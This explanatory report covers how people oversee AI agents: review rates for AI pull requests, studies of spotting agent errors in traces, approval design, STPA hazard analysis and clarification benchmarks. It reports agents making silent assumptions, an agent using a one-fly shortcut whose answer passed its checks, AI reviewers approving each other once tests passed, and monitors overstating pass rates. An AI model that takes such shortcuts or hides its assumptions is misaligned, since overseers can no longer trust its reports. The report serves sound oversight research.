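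An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Reviewers also paid no less attention to AI's work than to other work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

The share of changes later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that such measures miss undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The measures also miss most value-laden choices, because people reverse a change only after they notice something they dislike. For example, a threshold that made patients wait could stay in the code for years without adding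 to the number of reversed changes.

The AI coders in Shen and colleagues' experiments often approved each other's work once the tests passed, so automated review may not be thorough enough to fill the gap.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human review of public AI code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share held steady. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removed the difference, so a few very active people may account for it. Review was rarest for people running fleets of agents, at below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents can't explain all of the shortfall.

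### What people notice in an agent's record

More time would help reviewers only if they could tell from the record what an agent had done. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked a team of five AI agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this one question, and the log was 7,230 words long.

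*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors using an agent's "trace", its displayed record of plans, actions and reasons. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent operated a web browser for the user.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed.

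Daily tickets cost different amounts on different days, so the task required choosing which prices to use, and no fact could settle that choice. Three participants noticed this, and they wanted different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. The agent had chosen without asking any of them.

In the second study, people judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

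The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Each participant judged two correct answers and two wrong ones with each version. The numbers of wrong answers caught are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
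| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface but did not find more of them, and they were more confident when they were wrong. The study had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

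The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. They suspect the ticks contributed to the false confidence. The ticks are an example of what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption, because they show a verdict instead of the evidence.

A correct answer can also hide a bad method. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. On another group of flies, the same shortcut could easily have produced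 a wrong answer. The researchers found it only when they went through the agent's steps, which is a good reason to supervise the process as well as the result.

The laboratory's lead researcher could also check the work quickly without reading a log. For a task about when each leg touches the ground, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot is better evidence than an agent's explanation because it comes from the fly's movement.

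Even so, the plot can't reveal every mistake. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame, while the plot still looks right.

### Approving only what lasts

Since nobody can inspect everything, an overseer can let agents work freely and reserve approval for a few steps with lasting effects. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice that did this. Its operator, who had no formal training in software engineering, used coding agents to build a working platform for notes, scheduling and payroll.

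One agent wrote the code, and a second agent, which had not seen the first agent's conversation, reviewed each change. The operator approved the general approach before the work began, tried the result in a private test version and decided what went into the live system. The agents could also propose lessons for later sessions, but the project kept only those she approved. File permissions and the system's design prevented the agents from accessing live data.

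These were sensible places for her to use her authority. A lesson in the permanent instructions can affect every later session, so approving one lesson has more effect than correcting one piece of code. Restricting access works even when nobody is watching. The test version let her judge pages and procedures without understanding the code behind them.

The arrangement worked less well for things she couldn't see, such as whether the backups were usable. Several monitors checked that backup steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 85 of 100 checks passed, 5 failed and 10 never ran, such a report would show 94%, not 85%. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly flagged long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it,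 which disrupted the platform.

The operator responded by having faults recreated to see whether the tests would catch them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she explained.

Ferris and Bonilla studied one operator and one platform, and they don't claim that the arrangement reduced defects or made the platform secure. The operator was describing a process she had helped create. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

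The strongest argument for asking for only a few approvals is that the overseer has more time for each one. A manager with ten hours a month could spend 36 seconds on each of 1,000 choices or an hour on each of ten approvals. With only 36 seconds for each choice, the manager would probably approve more of them without comment, as the reviewers in He and colleagues' study did when their load grew.

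Aghion and Tirole's analysis helps a manager decide which steps need approval in advance. If she lets work go ahead and checks it later, she should overrule the agent only when the work does more harm than reversing it would. Advance approval is therefore most valuable for steps that are difficult or impossible to undo, such as deleting patients' records. She can check the rest afterwards, as long as she would find out if something was wrong.

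The double-booking threshold does not meet that condition. It would go live as part of a scheduler the manager had approved, but the manager could book an appointment in the test version and see that everything worked without learning who would be waiting a month later.

Approvals also tend to come under time pressure. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the more urgent a decision is, the more likely the principal is to accept the agent's proposal without investigating it thoroughly. Every approval becomes urgent when agents finish overnight and then sit idle until someone approves their work.

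An approval may be worse than none if the manager lacks the knowledge to judge what they are approving. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agent systems they observed put more effort into letting users intervene than into helping them understand what an agent has done, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Passi and Singh warn that users then become "moral crumple zones", a term for people who are better placed to take the blame for a failure than to prevent it.

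Approving a few steps is still a better use of an overseer's time than trying to inspect everything, particularly for access to data and for steps that can't be undone. But approval gives the overseer control over a value-laden choice only if a different choice by the builder would have changed the evidence the overseer sees. For example, a request to release the scheduler could include a simulation, based on last year's appointments, of how long each group of patients would wait, and those figures would change with the threshold. If the builder reported only that all tests passed, the overseer would see the same report whatever the threshold.

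## Ways to bring hidden choices back to the overseer

The clinic's manager will see how long each group of patients waits only if somebody realises that the double-booking threshold is a choice and reports its effects. Some remedies help find such choices, some help the manager make them, and others check that the finished system follows the manager's decisions. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on AI agents, mostly in 2026, but others are still proposals.

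### Starting from unacceptable outcomes

Leveson's method, which works down from losses to constraints, is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers use it in aviation and other high-risk industries. It has four steps:

1. List the losses that people refuse to accept, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller gets.
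3. For each control action, ask how it could produce a hazard.
4. Work out scenarios in which that would happen.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of ways an action can go wrong. It may be missing, incorrect, badly timed or out of sequence, or it may last too long or stop too early. Here is one line of analysis for the clinic:

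| Part of the analysis | Clinic |
|---|---|
| Loss | Patients who arrive on time wait so long that they give up on treatment |
| Hazard | One group of patients does nearly all the waiting |
| Control action | The scheduler double-books a slot |
| How it goes wrong | The patient missed earlier appointments only because they couldn't read the reminders |
| Scenario | Reminders go out in English, the predictor learns that these patients miss appointments, the scheduler double-books them, and the report gives only an overall average |
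| Constraint | The groups' average waits differ by no more than two minutes, and the report shows both |

The scenario runs through all four modules, and each of them could be meeting its specification.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to AI agents. In its example, an agent resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but tells colleagues why. To prevent this, the developer lists everyone the agent affects, what each of them values, and the loss if the agent fails to respect it. The developer then turns the important losses into rules that a program outside the agent can enforce. The program always blocks some actions, requires others, allows others freely, and asks the user to confirm the rest, so the user gets a question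 only when a real loss is possible.

In a formal model of the calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues found that the rules prevented leaks and still allowed ordinary rescheduling. They had not yet built the program to enforce them. Other researchers have applied STPA to the risk of losing control of advanced AI, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to AI tools that perform hazard analysis and identified hazards such as a model call that nobody logs. The case for using STPA on AI agents still rests mainly on analyses like these and needs a trial that compares finished projects.

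STPA's main drawback is its length. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. Reading the scenarios for two minutes each would take almost 11 hours. Language models can do much of the listing, but the manager should write the losses. If an AI system lists idle doctors as a loss but not waiting patients, the later steps are unlikely to add them.

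### Agents that ask before they assume

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can stop and ask. To measure whether this helps, researchers remove some information from a complete task and let the agent question a simulated user. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with 285 incomplete versions of office, coding and tool-use tasks. For 100 of these versions, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed the original task at least once in three tries. On those 100, its success rate was 47% when it could not ask about the missing information and 78% when it could.

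Instructions about the user's time also affected how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions. It asked 266 when Pu and colleagues told it the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. The benefit of asking fell by about a third. That may be a good trade-off for a manager with little time, if the remaining questions are the important ones.

Agents often fail to see that they need to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five information gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks, and most of the gaps became apparent only as the agent worked. Four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks with full information, but 5% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask. The test is strict, since one unfilled gap is enough to fail a task. The results are also already dated, because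 the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark has since reached about 80, higher than any of the four models scored on either of the study's main measures. Trinh and colleagues also improved a smaller model's questions through training, and *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions.

Better questioning may still miss the double-booking threshold. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks, including constraints such as which data the agent could open, and ran the tasks on 20 combinations of model and agent software.

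| Information missing | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

As expected, agents broke rules nobody had told them about. It matters more to an overseer that lacking those rules hardly hindered their work. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every agent that asked a question had received the complete instructions, success would have risen by 24 points where the goal was missing but only three where the constraints were missing. A scheduler's builder is like an agent missing constraints, because the software runs well without the manager's view on waiting.

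The timing of the answer also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information at set points during a task. When the goal was unclear, agents succeeded 78% of the time if they learned it a tenth of the way through, 50% if they learned it at 30%, and 40% if they never did. Answers about constraints stayed useful for longer. On coding tasks, the success rate was 81% with an early answer, 68% with one near the end, and 56% with none. Some of these figures come from only a few tasks, but they suggest that a manager should settle the goal before work starts and can still usefully correct a constraint later.

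Asking more questions does not always help. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance often levelled off or declined as agents asked more. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users requested computer tasks in their own words, and only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up for the loss in performance.

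Evidence from ordinary use is more encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). The double-booking rule could come up in such a question if the agent describes how each approach affects patients, not just how the code works.

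### Decisions that stay on record

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming assistant that saves the programmer's answers, which are easy to lose in a chat window. The programmer types in a goal, and an AI agent reads the existing code and asks yes-or-no questions, five at a time. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The programmer's answers go into a "Decision Bank", a list they can edit at any time. A second agent writes tests for each decision, and a third writes the program and runs the tests.

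Fourteen programmers each added two features to a website for managing academic conferences, one with Aporia and one with Claude Code. Both tools ran on the same model. The programmers then described from memory the rules their programs enforced, such as who could see which papers. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. They also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, but did not report significantly more effort.

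The evidence on hidden choices is weaker. Programmers failed to mention an average of 2.57 rules that were in their code when they used Claude Code and 1.71 when they used Aporia, a difference that could be due to chance. Aporia depends on its questioning agent to recognise which questions are worth asking, although programmers can add decisions of their own. One programmer added a rule excluding reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, but the website held no data on mentoring or funding. Eleven of the 14 programmers said they did not always engage with the tests.

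One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. A question's wording can encourage this. At the clinic, "Should the scheduler make good use of slots that patients are likely to miss?" and "Should patients who need an interpreter do all the waiting?" could describe the same rule, but an overseer would probably answer yes to the first and no to the second. An overseer can guard against this by asking for a number or a choice between outcomes. They could also put both versions to different colleagues and compare the answers.

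A record of every choice would soon be too long to read. To study how people use Claude, Anthropic built a model that lists the meaningful decisions in a coding session and labels who made each one. A similar program could draft a decision record and send the overseer only the choices that shift a burden onto someone outside the module.

Suppose the filter catches nine of the ten value-laden choices in the earlier example of 2,000 open choices, but wrongly flags 2% of the other 1,990. The manager gets about 49 entries, which take about four hours to review at five minutes each. That is far less than the 67 hours needed for a quick look at everything, but the manager still never sees one of the value-laden choices. Nobody has measured how accurate such a filter would be.

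### One page for the manager

The double-booking threshold should have its own page. This version uses the earlier example of 100 patients who miss 10% of their appointments and 100 who miss 30%, and assumes that the second group are the patients who need an interpreter.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many patients' waits are as bad as one empty slot? |
| Current answer | Three. The scheduler's builder chose this by setting the threshold at 25%. |
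| Who waits | Patients who need an interpreter, for 10.5 minutes on average. Nobody else waits. |
| If you don't answer by Friday | The scheduler will not double-book anyone. You can change this at any time. |
| What could make these figures wrong | On busy days, delays may spread to later patients. A change to the reminders would change who turns up. |

The alternatives follow on the same page:

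| Your answer | Who shares slots | Average wait, interpreter needed | Average wait, others | Slots used | Slots left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2.3 waits | Nobody | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 200 | 40 |
| Between 2.3 and 9 | Patients who need an interpreter | 10.5 minutes | 0 minutes | 150 | 14.5 |
| More than 9 | Everyone, within their own group | 10.5 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 100 | 5 |
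| Share the waiting equally | 100 patients chosen at random | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 150 | 22 |

The manager doesn't need an exact ratio, since every ratio from 2.3 to 9 leads to the same schedule. No ratio produces the equal waits in the last row, so asking the manager only for a number would have left out an option they may prefer.

The default also involves a value judgment. Without double-booking, the burden falls first on the clinic, whose manager can end it by answering. If the builder's setting stayed in place, a late answer would put no burden on the manager while patients waited. But giving everyone a separate slot takes 50 more slots than the current schedule, so a full clinic would have to offer patients later dates. Random sharing might be a better default for a full clinic.

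### Copying the answer into every module

Suppose the manager chooses equal waiting, with a difference of at most two minutes. The simplest way to pass this on is to copy it word for word into the instructions for every module. Huang and colleagues found that agents respected the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the instructions were complete, 46.6% when the constraints were ambiguous and 4.7% when they were missing. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, giving every coder a safety document also improved the teams' results.

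Zhang and colleagues used agents that all worked from one shared plan to write an operating system. When a requirement changes, their system updates the specifications of the affected modules and any others that rely on them, so outdated copies don't remain. On 11 repairs to Linux, the system was 1.8 times as accurate as OpenAI's Codex. It also had specialised knowledge and a review stage, so the improvement can't be credited to the shared plan alone.

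Copying constraints into every module's instructions takes little effort, but they can conflict. Suppose the clinic can't meet both the two-minute limit and a limit on doctors' idle time. The scheduler's builder might sacrifice one limit while the reminder service's builder sacrifices the other. The instructions therefore need to specify which limit takes priority, or require builders to stop and report the conflict.

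Someone can often find contradictions in a task description before work begins. In Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, 22% of the gaps were contradictions. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read only the task description and couldn't explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the text.

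### A reviewer who holds the whole problem

Even if constraints reach every builder, they may still fail when the modules are combined, so someone should examine the assembled system and have the power to stop its release. This reviewer receives the overall goal, the manager's decisions and all the modules, then either releases the system or lists the changes it needs. In the closest test of this role, Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, a safety lead helped a great deal with sepsis but hardly at all with misinformation.

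As people gain experience with AI agents, they may shift from approving each step to watching the overall direction. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

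A reviewer who reads everything in the 60-decision project would again have to consider all 1,770 pairs, losing much of the work that the modules saved. A reviewer responsible for a single requirement would have fewer pairs to consider. If equal waiting depends on 12 of the decisions, that reviewer reads the full list once to find them, then considers 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs. STPA can help find the 12, since each scenario lists the modules involved, but the reviewer may still miss a relevant decision that nobody has connected with waiting.

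### Tests written from the goal

A module's tests come from its specification, so they share its omissions. To avoid this, someone who has not read the specifications can write tests for the whole system from the manager's original goal and later decisions. For the clinic, the tester would run the four modules together on last year's appointments, including the busiest days, and compare the average and longest waits for each group.

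These tests have to cover the constraints as well as the task. If Huang and colleagues had checked only whether agents finished, removing the constraints would have seemed harmless, since 77.5% of the runs passed. Even a complete result may not satisfy the person who asked for it. In Li and colleagues' PersonaCUABench experiments, simulated users gave the top rating to only 62.7% of the fully completed tasks they had requested in their own words.

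The tester can check the tests by deliberately introducing a fault, as the healthcare practice's operator did. If the tester sets the threshold back to 25%, a test of the two-minute limit should fail.

The clinic should repeat the tests whenever an agent rebuilds a module. Huang and colleagues gave agents the same incomplete instructions three times. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in 39.9% of cases but all three times in only 11.0%, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

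These findings support testing the whole system and its constraints, but none of the studies compared tests written from the goal with tests written from module specifications. The clinic's main expense would be a realistic simulation. The clinic should also check each month's actual waiting times against the two-minute limit, because last year's appointments don't reflect how patients respond to new reminders.
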